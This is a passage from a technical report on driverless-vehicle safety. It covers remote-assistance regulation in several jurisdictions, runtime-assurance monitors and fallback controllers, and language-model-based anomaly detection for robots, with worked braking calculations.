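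Waymo said after the blackout that it had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers worldwide to deal with its cars. This training helps with a single car at an accident, but there may still be too few officers to move a hundred cars.

The San Francisco Fire Department has repeatedly complained about driverless cars entering emergency zones, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on 28 April that require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Officials can also declare an emergency area, after which companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Digital Policy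 Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* records that the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July.

Emergency crews need a dedicated line for ordering cars out of an area. In the hypothetical overloaded fleet, a firefighter's call in the ordinary queue would take half an hour to reach an agent. The order also has to reach the cars, so it would fail in an outage like the one suspected in Wuhan.

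### Who must be available, and what they may order

The four sets of rules below differ in how much they require of the people in the control room.

| Jurisdiction | Who must be available | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A technical supervisor | Approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes, or deactivate the system |
| European Union | A remote intervention operator, if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one | Clear a stopped vehicle to restart, or ask it to move at up to 6 km/h, but not drive it |
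| United Kingdom | A licensed operator responsible for detecting and handling problems | Largely left to later regulations |
| California | Qualified remote staff, and someone to answer emergency services within 30 seconds | Advise the car, or drive it if qualified as a remote driver |

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, does not require the technical supervisor to watch every car constantly. When a car cannot continue normally and proposes a manoeuvre, the supervisor must assess the manoeuvre. If the car has put itself in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once. The car must not carry out an order that would endanger people. If it loses its radio link, it must put itself in a minimal risk condition in the safest possible place. This last rule is sensible for one car, but if a network fails across a city, every car has to look for such a place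 at the same time. A separate ordinance has allowed trials of remote driving since December 2025.

The EU regulation on driverless vehicles gives manufacturers more discretion, because it requires a remote operator only if the vehicle's safety concept needs one.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle drives autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A vehicle that relied on remote staff to brake would therefore not qualify. The Act makes a licensed operator responsible for journeys without a driver but leaves the details to regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and planned to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027.

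California's rules set licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Depending on the permit, companies must also report immobilised vehicles, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* notes that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. A smaller fleet means fewer vehicles that may need help at once, which can overload remote assistants.

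Another California law, Senate Bill 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when robotaxis obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

### Should the law fix the number of assistants?

Operators mainly argue that assistance is advisory. They say the ADS does all the driving, avoids collisions by itself and can pull over without help. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with actual conditions. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves, so the number of requests would be a poor measure of safety.

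Critics respond that outsiders can't check this. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often staff intervene. His office also argues that a car that pulls over when it loses contact still needs that contact to continue its trip. No federal standard sets qualifications, response times or staffing. Markey's office reports that he has called on NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation to restrict how companies use remote operators.

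The companies are probably right that remote assistants rarely prevent a crash in the last second, because an answer that takes several seconds would come too late. But in San Francisco, cars stayed stopped in the road because answers came late, and in Austin, a wrong answer sent a car past a school bus. Even if assistance is rare, it can determine what happens when the car's confidence is lowest. The companies could largely settle how rare it is by publishing the number of requests, the share that changed the car's plan and the longest waits.

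Senator Dave Cortese, who introduced Senate Bill 1246 in California, wanted it to limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor. A fixed ratio is easy to enforce but hard to set well. In the invented fleet, with one agent for every 80 cars, agents can answer almost immediately on an ordinary day. To cover the tenfold surge, the law would have to require one for every 12, and most of those agents would have nothing to do for most of the year. A fixed ratio also wouldn't help cars that have lost their connection.

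Limiting how long cars wait for remote help during a surge in requests, and requiring proof that they can clear the road without it, would address both stoppages more directly. To test the cars, a regulator could have the operator cut the link to a few dozen of them on a quiet night, with staff nearby, and count how many end up stopped in a traffic lane.

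## Switching to a verified fallback controller

A remote assistant takes seconds to respond and a driver may need ten seconds, so neither can help with a hazard one second away. An onboard fallback controller can take over within a tenth of a second. In runtime assurance (RTA), a trusted monitor overrides an untrusted function before the function can break a safety limit. The untrusted function may be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because the safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback.

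If the car's software speeds up towards a stationary lorry, the monitor only has to check whether the car still has room to stop. It doesn't have to identify the cause, which could be smoke, a cracked lens or an attacker.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Runtime assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto, Sha and two others on upgrading control software safely while it runs. In 2001 Sha applied the idea to aircraft and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity".

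The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller, a simple controller and a switch. The high-performance controller operates the machine as long as it causes no danger. The simple controller may drive jerkily or abandon the trip, but it only has to keep the machine safe, so engineers can analyse and test it far more thoroughly.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that, with runtime assurance, verifying safety gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex and need not be repeated after each update. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

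Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, raises the more basic question of whether anyone can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component they guard. This is clearly possible when the backup only brakes in a straight line, but much less clear when it must pull over through traffic, because it then needs its own perception of the lanes and other vehicles.

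### The recoverable set

A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to show why a monitor can't simply wait for a safety limit to break. It has to keep the machine inside the recoverable set, meaning the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. For a car at speed $v$ that is a distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle and whose fallback brakes at $b$, these are the states in which

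$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The recoverable set depends on the fallback as well as the car. A fallback that can brake and steer around an obstacle has a larger recoverable set than one that can only brake.

A digital controller issues a new command at regular intervals, or cycles. The switching rule permits a command only if every state it could lead to within one cycle is in the recoverable set. They must all be in the set because a command can have more than one outcome, for instance when the road's grip is uncertain. If any of them is outside the set, the fallback takes over. A car that starts inside the set stays there, because in each cycle it either follows a permitted command or switches to a fallback that can keep it safe from its current state.

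Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, its main controller can accelerate at up to $a$ = 2 m/s², a cycle lasts $T$ = 0.1 seconds and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². In the worst case, the car accelerates for the whole cycle and only then brakes. The distance it needs is

$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} = 1.01 + 10.40 \approx 11.4 \text{ metres}.$$

The switch must therefore act before the gap falls below about 11.4 metres. If the sensors and computer add another 0.2 seconds of delay, during which the car may keep accelerating, this minimum gap rises by about three metres.

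The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions about the brakes are accurate. If a wet road allows braking at only 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, a car that switches at the last permitted moment needs 13 metres to stop but has 10.4, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.6 m/s (16 km/h).

### What ASTM F3269-21 requires

The standards body ASTM International turned this design into a standard for uncrewed aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The first edition appeared in 2017. ASTM approved the second in July 2021 and lists it as active, so it appears to be current.

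The standard distinguishes assured from unassured data and functions. Data or a function is assured if there is enough evidence that its makers developed it with acceptable rigour. The untrusted part, which the standard calls the complex function, is unassured, so the four parts that guard it must all be assured.

| Part | What the standard requires | What the applicant decides |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Clean up all unassured data, check all data for consistency, and attach quality figures such as accuracy and delay | Which checks to use and how strict to make them |
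| Safety monitor | Watch continuously, detect that the system will leave its safe state, and select exactly one source of commands | The thresholds, the acceptable rate of false alarms and the order of priority among recoveries |
| Switch | Obey only the monitor and pass on exactly one source of commands at all times | How to build it |
| Recovery function | Use only assured data, have an output ready when the monitor selects it, and keep the system within its bounds | The manoeuvre, and whether control returns afterwards |

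The designer sets two limits. Crossing the inner limit, the trigger threshold, activates a recovery function. If the system crosses the outer limit, runtime assurance has failed. The distance between the limits must be large enough to allow for all the delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and the standard requires the designer to quantify these delays.

The designer must also work out where the protection applies. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and $D_{RF}$ the set in which at least one recovery function works, the system has coverage only in

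$$D_{RTA} = D_{RF} \cap D_M.$$

The designer must ensure that the system operates only there. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the second edition, add that the guarding parts need the same level of assurance that regulators would have required of the complex function. Runtime assurance therefore moves verification to simpler parts without lowering the required level of assurance.

The input manager is responsible for catching abnormal data, but ASTM's examples are fairly easy ones. A compass reading must lie between 0 and 360 degrees, and a message must arrive on time and intact. An image of smoke would pass such checks because every pixel is valid. The consistency check is more promising because it compares independent measurements with known models of behaviour. It might reveal, for instance, that radar detects a lorry where the camera shows an empty road. But the standard does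 not specify how much checking a camera's output needs to count as assured data.

### The system that pulls fighter pilots out of dives

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9g. The jet went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded cockpit voice called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", while the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, the jet would have fallen 3,000 feet in a little over three seconds. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with this case.

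Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the unassured function. The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and takes over when that path meets the stored terrain data plus a safety buffer. In the F-16, it always rolls to wings level and pulls up at 5g, then returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. A single manoeuvre is easier to verify in advance, and pilots recognise it from their own training.

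The developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions only third. The system must not activate during a landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when equipment it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffers for low flying or turn the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose all its protection.

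To avoid such recoveries, the developers needed to know when a pilot would consider one premature. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. The developers measured how much time was left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and chose 1.5 seconds as the threshold. An activation with less than 1.5 seconds left does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have reacted. The system therefore has only those 1.5 seconds in which to start a recovery that is neither a nuisance nor too late.

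The F-16 fleet received Auto GCAS in 2014–15 and the F-35 fleet in late 2019. Hook and Skoog report in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that it had saved nine lives by about 2020, though that count is now old. The saves are strong evidence that a verified fallback can work in service. However, the ground is an unusually easy hazard to handle because it doesn't move and engineers can map it beforehand, whereas a car has to detect most of its obstacles as it drives.

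### Checking the escape route during the trip

A formula describes the recoverable set for a car braking in a straight line. Calculating the set in advance for an aircraft with many variables may be impractical or give a set much smaller than the true one. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by simulating its recovery in flight.

The general method simulates the fallback controller from the state that a command would lead to. The monitor permits the command only if the simulated path stays within the safety limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car, a holding circle for an aeroplane or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. This method copes well with changing surroundings, because a new obstacle only changes the simulation. But the simulation becomes less accurate as the path gets longer.

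Online reachability analysis calculates all the paths the system could follow, given limits on model errors and on disturbances such as wind. These paths form a tube around the expected path, and the whole tube has to avoid the obstacle. This gives a stronger guarantee than one simulated path, but it requires more computing and causes more interventions, because a wide tube touches obstacles that the real vehicle would have missed.

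Checking during the trip also makes it possible to use a fallback that nobody verified in advance. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a system in which the main controller proposes a sequence of future commands in each cycle, and the safety software simulates the sequence to check that it leads back to a region known to be safe. If it does, the software stores the sequence, so a checked escape plan is always in memory. If the main controller's next proposal fails the check, the system carries out the stored sequence and then stays under backup control permanently. For a car, though, the stored sequence may no longer be safe if a pedestrian has stepped into the road since the last check.

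### Adjusting the command instead of replacing it

A switch replaces the main controller's command completely. A control barrier function instead lets a filter alter the command as little as possible. It is a quantity $h$ that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter allows $h$ to shrink only slowly when it is already small:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ a constant that the designer chooses. Among all the commands $u$ that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the requested command $u_{des}$, which means minimising $(u-u_{des})^2$.

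In the braking example, $h = d - v^2/2b$. The gap shrinks at the rate $v$ and the speed changes at the rate $u$, so $\dot h = -v - vu/b$. Putting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration that the filter permits:

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table compares the two methods for a car travelling at 10 m/s whose main controller keeps requesting an acceleration of 2 m/s², with $\alpha$ = 1 per second.

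| Gap | Acceleration with the filter | Acceleration with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| 15 m | −2.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 12 m | −4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 11 m | −4.5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter makes the smallest possible change at each moment, but it starts intervening more than twice as far from the obstacle as the switch does. The switch then brakes as hard as the fallback can. Passengers and following drivers would generally prefer the filter, while a fighter pilot flying low on purpose might prefer the switch. The designer can also choose a larger $\alpha$, such as 5, at which the filter first intervenes at 12.8 metres and behaves much more like a switch.

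Filters need more computation and a model that the software can use to calculate rates of change. The designer must also prove that at least one permitted command exists in every state, which is difficult when several conditions apply at once. Hobbs and colleagues consider the Simplex design the shorter route to certification.

### Switching back

After a recovery, the monitor must determine when the main controller may resume. If it returns control as soon as the rule allows, the system may chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth between controllers. With a gap of 11.40 metres, the car in the example would brake for one cycle, meet the rule again, accelerate for one cycle and then have to brake again. These reversals wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. ASTM advises designers to prevent chattering and requires them to prevent harmful jolts when control switches.

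One remedy is hysteresis, which sets a separate threshold for leaving a cautious mode. Another is to blend the two controllers' commands near the edge of the set. A third is latching, in which the fallback keeps control until a separate condition releases it. That condition is being clear of the ground for Auto GCAS, and a person resetting the computer for some other systems.

ASTM requires the monitor to be able to return control but accepts that a return may be impossible or undesirable. In the 2017 edition of its standard, ASTM distinguished temporary recoveries from terminal ones, in which the fallback keeps control until the flight ends. ASTM also suggested there that repeated recoveries on one flight may show that the complex function is not working properly, which seems a sensible reason to stop returning control to it.

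Terminal recoveries, in which the fallback controller does not hand control back, are easier to design. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a policy to decide when to switch to the fallback, and this policy consistently did better in a flight simulator than one designed by people. The paper covered only terminal recoveries and left the return of control to future work.

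Switching back to the main controller is hardest when an abnormal input triggered the fallback. A car that is back inside its recoverable set has room to stop, but its camera may still be faulty. Cofer describes a system for guiding aircraft along taxiways in which a neural network estimates the position of the centre line from camera images, and independent monitors can command the aircraft to slow down or halt. Another monitor tests whether the images resemble the network's training data, and its result helps determine when the aircraft may resume normal taxiing.

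### Limits that are too cautious

Designers can make a recoverable set safer in theory by assuming weaker brakes, larger errors and longer delays. If they assume braking at 3 m/s² instead of 5, the car travelling at 10 m/s must switch at 18.4 metres instead of 11.4. With that assumption, a monitor that also treated the vehicle ahead as stationary would brake at a gap of 15 metres, which is normal in city traffic. Passengers would soon stop using the car, and drivers behind it would face more sudden braking.

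Slowing down earlier is often a better way to gain room than setting a cautious limit on when to stop. At 5 m/s, the car in the example needs only 3.2 metres to stop instead of 11.4. The monitors in the taxiway system can also slow the aircraft, which shortens its stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Those better estimates resolve many uncertainties before the aircraft has to stop on a runway.

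### Recoveries that conflict

One monitor in a car may command hard braking because a pedestrian is ahead, while another prohibits it because a lorry is close behind. Both hazards may be real. ASTM requires recoveries to be ranked by priority and an arbitrator to select exactly one, but it leaves the ranking to the designer. One option it mentions is choosing the recovery with the least risky outcome.

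Designers can combine the monitors into one system that looks for a manoeuvre acceptable to all of them. For example, when another aircraft is on a collision course at low altitude, an integrated system for fighters discards every evasive manoeuvre that would hit the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, combining monitors gives better solutions but greatly increases cost and development time.

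Keeping the monitors separate makes each one easier to verify and replace. Hook and Skoog describe an architecture for uncrewed aircraft in which NASA and the University of Tulsa took this approach. Each monitor reports the consequence of the violation it predicts, and a selector deals with the most serious one first. The aircraft might therefore climb to avoid a hillside even if it leaves its permitted area as a result. That is usually the right choice, but the ranking has to include judgements such as when to sacrifice the aircraft to protect people. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on arbitration, and a fixed ranking seems inadequate for the car, where the better choice depends on how close the pedestrian and the lorry are.

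### A test with faulty route commands

A command can be safe for the next few seconds but still prevent a vehicle from completing its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) injected faults into the high-level commands of a simulated car on a highway. The faults led the car to skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or use up its fuel budget. A monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected commands that would endanger the car or prevent it from completing the trip. A fallback controller then slowed the car and kept it in its lane.

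Each method was tested in 108 runs. With no runtime assurance, the car completed its mission in 44% of them. With a Simplex-style monitor that checked only driving safety, the rate was also 44%, and the monitor detected none of the mission faults. With the new monitor, the rate was 73%. The comparison is a little unfair because the Simplex-style monitor had no information about checkpoints, but it shows that a monitor protects only against the violations its designers define.

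The success rate rose from 52% with a one-step prediction to 72% with four steps, and hardly changed with longer predictions. In runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 1% of good commands at one step, 8% at four, 11% at six and 2% at eight. These rates probably vary erratically because the sample was small. The other averages for these runs are all multiples of one-sixth, as they would be if there were only six runs.

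In all 30 unsuccessful runs, the mission failed even though the fallback had activated. Of these runs, 24 involved a failure of basic driving safety, and dense traffic contributed to 21. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback needs improvement more than the detection does. In Simplex terms, the monitor switched to a controller without a proven recoverable set, so a switch could come too late or lead to a new danger. The experiment supports predictive monitoring, but it did not test a verified fallback.

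### The proof depends on the state estimate

The switching rule guarantees safety only for the state that the monitor calculates, which may differ from the car's true state. Suppose the monitor overestimates the gap to an obstacle by five metres and everything else works correctly. When the monitor calculates a gap of 11.4 metres and permits one last cycle of acceleration, the true gap is 6.4 metres. The fallback then brakes as designed, but the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

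If the designers know the estimate is never wrong by more than one metre, they can add that metre to the threshold. They may have good evidence for such a figure for radar in clear weather, but nobody has one for a camera facing smoke unlike anything in its tests. The problem is worse if the monitor uses the same camera as the main controller, because one bad image can then both cause the dangerous command and hide the danger from the monitor.

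Auto GCAS stays inactive when a system it depends on is known to have failed, because wrong navigation data might make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. This is acceptable in a fighter because the pilot is nearly always conscious and can fly without it. A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it needs a fallback that still works when its position or surroundings are in doubt.

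## Keeping a fallback available when perception itself is in doubt

Switching to a fallback controller helps only if the fallback has better information than the main controller or needs less. When smoke turns a vehicle's camera image grey, that image can cause errors in both the planner and its monitor, and a fallback that steers for the hard shoulder may rely on the same image.

Engineers have three main ways to deal with this shared-input problem. They can add a second perception system that works differently. They can choose a fallback that needs less information, such as braking in a straight line. Or they can make the planner always keep an escape route open, so the car still has somewhere to go while a slower system assesses the alarm.

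### A second way of perceiving the road

Traditional safety monitors compare independent observations of the same thing. Dario and colleagues point out that this is hard for computer vision, because neural networks have no straightforward alternative for interpreting images. A different sensor can avoid this problem, since simple geometry can find objects in lidar data.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a car with two perception paths. The main path runs several neural networks on data from different sensors. A function monitor compares the objects the networks detect within a zone around the car. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. If one network's results differ from the majority's, a voter excludes that network and the system merges the remaining results.

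The backup path groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It uses no neural networks. When an anomaly monitor detects a camera image unlike the training data, the car should switch to the backup path and then either continue with restrictions or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The team tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. In one test, a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the road. The camera network detected a truck but the lidar network detected no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. In another test, a person lay in the car's path, and the car stopped after the anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture. After the team retrained the network on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an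 alarm.

These tests were qualitative and did not include the switch to the backup path, as Aslam and colleagues acknowledge. They show that the monitors can stop a car, but not that the car can keep driving on the simpler perception. With only two networks, there is also no majority to indicate which one is wrong when they disagree.

The backup path also has weaknesses. It shares the lidar with one of the neural networks, so smoke thick enough to scatter laser light would affect both. It may also fail in unusual scenes because it relies on fixed shapes. A person lying in the road doesn't look much like an upright cylinder, so the backup might miss the person who triggered the switch.

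### A fallback that needs less information

A drone that can no longer trust its camera may still be able to measure its speed and orientation. It can't avoid obstacles in flight with those measurements alone, but once it has landed in a field it doesn't need to. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, call such a destination a recovery set. It is a set of safe states in which the robot can remain using only the measurements that still work. (The recoverable set in runtime assurance also includes the states from which a fallback can still reach safety.)

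Some robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and spoken or written instructions into movements, use a similar idea. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a method that returns the robot to a safe state when it physically stalls, without first working out why. The survey warns that the delay from diagnosing a problem can cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. A car on a motorway can't reverse, so its nearest equivalent is to brake.

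A robot whose perception fails still has to reach its recovery set. A drone that descends when its camera fails may land on a busy road, so its planner has to prepare for the failure in advance.

### Two plans with the same first step

In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several seconds of commands, carries out only the first, and then plans again. The fallback-safe version makes two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the camera, while the fallback plan uses only measurements that should still be usable if the camera fails. The fallback plan must end in a recovery set.

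Both plans must begin with the same command. If an alarm comes at the next step, the robot has already completed the first step of its fallback plan and can carry out the rest. If no alarm comes, the controller makes a new pair of plans.

The fallback plan also has to tolerate wind and small errors in the estimated position. The planner checks every position the robot could reach if both stay within set limits. A higher limit on position error makes the robot move more cautiously, but a lower one makes the fallback trigger more often.

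In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down while it could still land on the near side, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A second drone looked for a landing place only after its camera had failed, and came down on the road.

### What the guarantee promises

The fallback plan is reliable only if the alarm comes by the time the position error exceeds its limit. Sinha and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to cap how often a prediction fails. They record trial runs where the true position is known and note the anomaly score when the error first exceeds the limit.

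Let $n$ be the number of trial runs with such a failure and $\delta$ the miss rate chosen for the monitor. The probability that the robot stays within its safety limits for a whole run is then at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{1}{n+1}-D.$$

Here $D$ measures how much the failures in service differ statistically from those in the trials. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap. With $n$ = 49 and $\delta$ = 8%, the guarantee is 90% if $D$ is 0 and 70% if $D$ is 0.2.

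The guarantee assumes that the robot starts with a fallback plan, that the surviving measurements are accurate, that disturbances stay within their limits and that the recovery set is safe. $D$ is the most doubtful part, because nobody can calculate a tight limit for it without further assumptions, and it may be large for smoke unlike anything in the trials. More trials would help, but Hodge and colleagues note that some safety-critical data are too expensive or dangerous to collect.

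The 10% miss rate allowed by a 90% guarantee applies only to runs in which perception fails, so undetected failures can still be rare. If perception fails on one trip in a thousand and the monitor misses one failure in ten, a fleet of 1,000 cars making 20 trips each per day would have two undetected failures a day, not all of which would cause a crash. Lowering the guaranteed miss rate to one in a thousand would take at least 1,000 recorded failures.

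In the main test, an aircraft taxied along a runway in a flight simulator. Its neural network had learned from 40,000 images of clear mornings, but the simulator added rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which required knowing only the aircraft's speed.

After 100 calibration runs, the team ran 900 tests. With a total risk tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback cut short would otherwise have ended in failure. This is a good result from few trials, but the test weather came from the same mix as the calibration weather, so $D$ was 0 by design. The method also cannot return the aircraft to normal operation after an alarm, and a stopped aircraft is safe only if nothing else is using the runway.

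### How much road an assessment uses up

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its monitor flags an unfamiliar object. A slower system needs two seconds to determine whether the car should pull into a lay-by ahead. If the car keeps its speed while it waits, it covers 30 metres, and stopping at 3 m/s² takes another 37.5 metres. It can then no longer stop in a lay-by that was less than 67.5 metres ahead when the monitor flagged the object.

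Slowing down during the assessment preserves closer stopping places.

| Braking during the 2 s | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Nearest lay-by still usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | 15 m/s | 67.5 m |
| 1 m/s² | 28 m | 13 m/s | 56.2 m |
| 2 m/s² | 26 m | 11 m/s | 46.2 m |
| 3 m/s² | 24 m | 9 m/s | 37.5 m |

Braking at 1 m/s², the mildest rate in the table, keeps a lay-by 60 metres ahead available if the car starts braking at once. If the object turns out to be harmless, the car has lost only two metres and a little speed.

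### Asking a language model which fallback to use

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system with this kind of delay built in. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a small language model turns the description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. AESOP compares this list with those of normal scenes, which takes about 0.05 seconds on a computer designed for small robots. If none are similar, a large language model decides whether to continue or which fallback to use from a fixed list.

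While the planner waits for the language model's answer, it keeps one plan for each fallback that is still possible. The plans share the same commands until the latest time the answer is expected, and then they branch. This usually makes the robot slow down, and it speeds up again if the language model classifies the scene as harmless.

In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the landing area that the language model had chosen. An earlier fallback planner that ignored the delay did so in 23% of flights, and one that started planning only after the danger was detected did so in 15%. These figures show that AESOP keeps the possible landing areas within reach, but not that the language model chose the right one.

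A separate test measured that judgement by asking language models to distinguish dangerous anomalies from harmless ones in written descriptions of air taxi scenes.

| Model, reasoning step by step | Dangerous scenes caught | Harmless scenes flagged | Average response time on the drone task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |

The better model, GPT-4, is much too slow for a car. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² would stop in 15 seconds, before GPT-4 returned an answer. Both models are old, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate, but a query still depends on the mobile network.

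For the real drone, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Sinha and colleagues allowed 4.3 seconds for each answer. In a trial of 500 queries, 95% of the answers arrived within that time. No answer was late during the flights, but the guarantee that the chosen fallback stays reachable doesn't cover late answers. The paper doesn't specify what the robot should do when an answer is late. A sensible default would be the fallback that needs the least information, and the robot would have to start it before the plans branch.

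*RESCUE* (2026), a later study of robots controlled by vision-language-action models, points out that an alarm can come too late for useful recovery. It also calculates that, under its assumed costs, a monitor that stops and resets the robot is worse than no monitor if its false-alarm rate exceeds roughly 3%, even if it detects every failure immediately. This is another reason to slow down and check again before stopping and resetting.

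### Preparing fallbacks before the alarm

AESOP can choose only from predefined fallbacks. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes the general trade-off between fixed responses, which are simple and predictable, and a planner, which can produce responses that nobody listed in advance.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that takes the second approach but does the slow work in advance. An engineer supplies a general description of a fallback, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks suitable points in the camera image, and FORTRESS stores their three-dimensional positions.

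Another model lists about ten general dangers, such as high temperatures or being near a person. FORTRESS compares the description of each place with these dangers and treats the place as unsafe if its description is closer to one of them than nearly all descriptions of safe places are. It can therefore accept a ladder but avoid a person standing on one, even if its records contain no accidents with ladders.

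FORTRESS takes about 6 seconds to find possible destinations and 4 to 16 seconds to list the dangers, depending on the model. After an alarm, it needs only 0.01 seconds for a safety check and 1.3 seconds on average to plan a path. That is fast enough for a drone that can hover, but a car at 15 m/s would travel about 19 metres in that time, so it would need to brake while it plans.

In tests on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version of FORTRESS recognised 82% of the dangerous descriptions and 98% of the safe ones. The reasoning model o4-mini, when asked directly, recognised all the dangerous descriptions but only 70% of the safe ones. Ganai and colleagues rank their method higher because they average the two rates. For a robot working near people, missing 18% of the dangers may matter more than refusing some safe places. The version that did best on the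 robot did not do best for boats or road vehicles, so a designer couldn't be sure which version to choose for a new setting.

### Is the escape route really there?

A planner can guarantee that a drone reaches a certain roof, but the roof may have people on it. FORTRESS's image model sometimes proposed destinations close to people or cars. The later safety check may reject those destinations, but it also relies on cameras and an object detector. If smoke caused the alarm, the same smoke may hide what is on the roof.

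AESOP has the same weakness, because its fast detector and its large language model both depend on the object detector's descriptions. In simulated driving scenes, the fast detector's accuracy was about 94% when the researchers corrected the descriptions by hand, which isn't possible on the road, and 70% at best when they didn't. The object detector tended to describe real stop signs in the simulation as pictures of stop signs, which made them hard to tell from stop signs on billboards.

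The problem persists in 2026 designs. *ProAct-VLM* (2026) has a robot replan when the scene changes, but assumes that the camera sees the robot's whole workspace. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) includes a partial remedy. An image model may be confident about a distant object but become less confident as the robot approaches, so the robot replans when an action no longer looks safe. A car could recheck a lay-by in the same way, but would still need somewhere else to stop if the lay-by was occupied.

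A destination found before the alarm is more trustworthy than one found afterwards, because the camera was probably still working, but it gets out of date. FORTRESS's stored destinations are also stationary, which rules out a fallback such as merging into a gap in traffic. The car in the smoke can use the lay-by's stored position to choose a direction, but it should use radar or lidar to confirm that the space is free.

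### From a laboratory drone to a car

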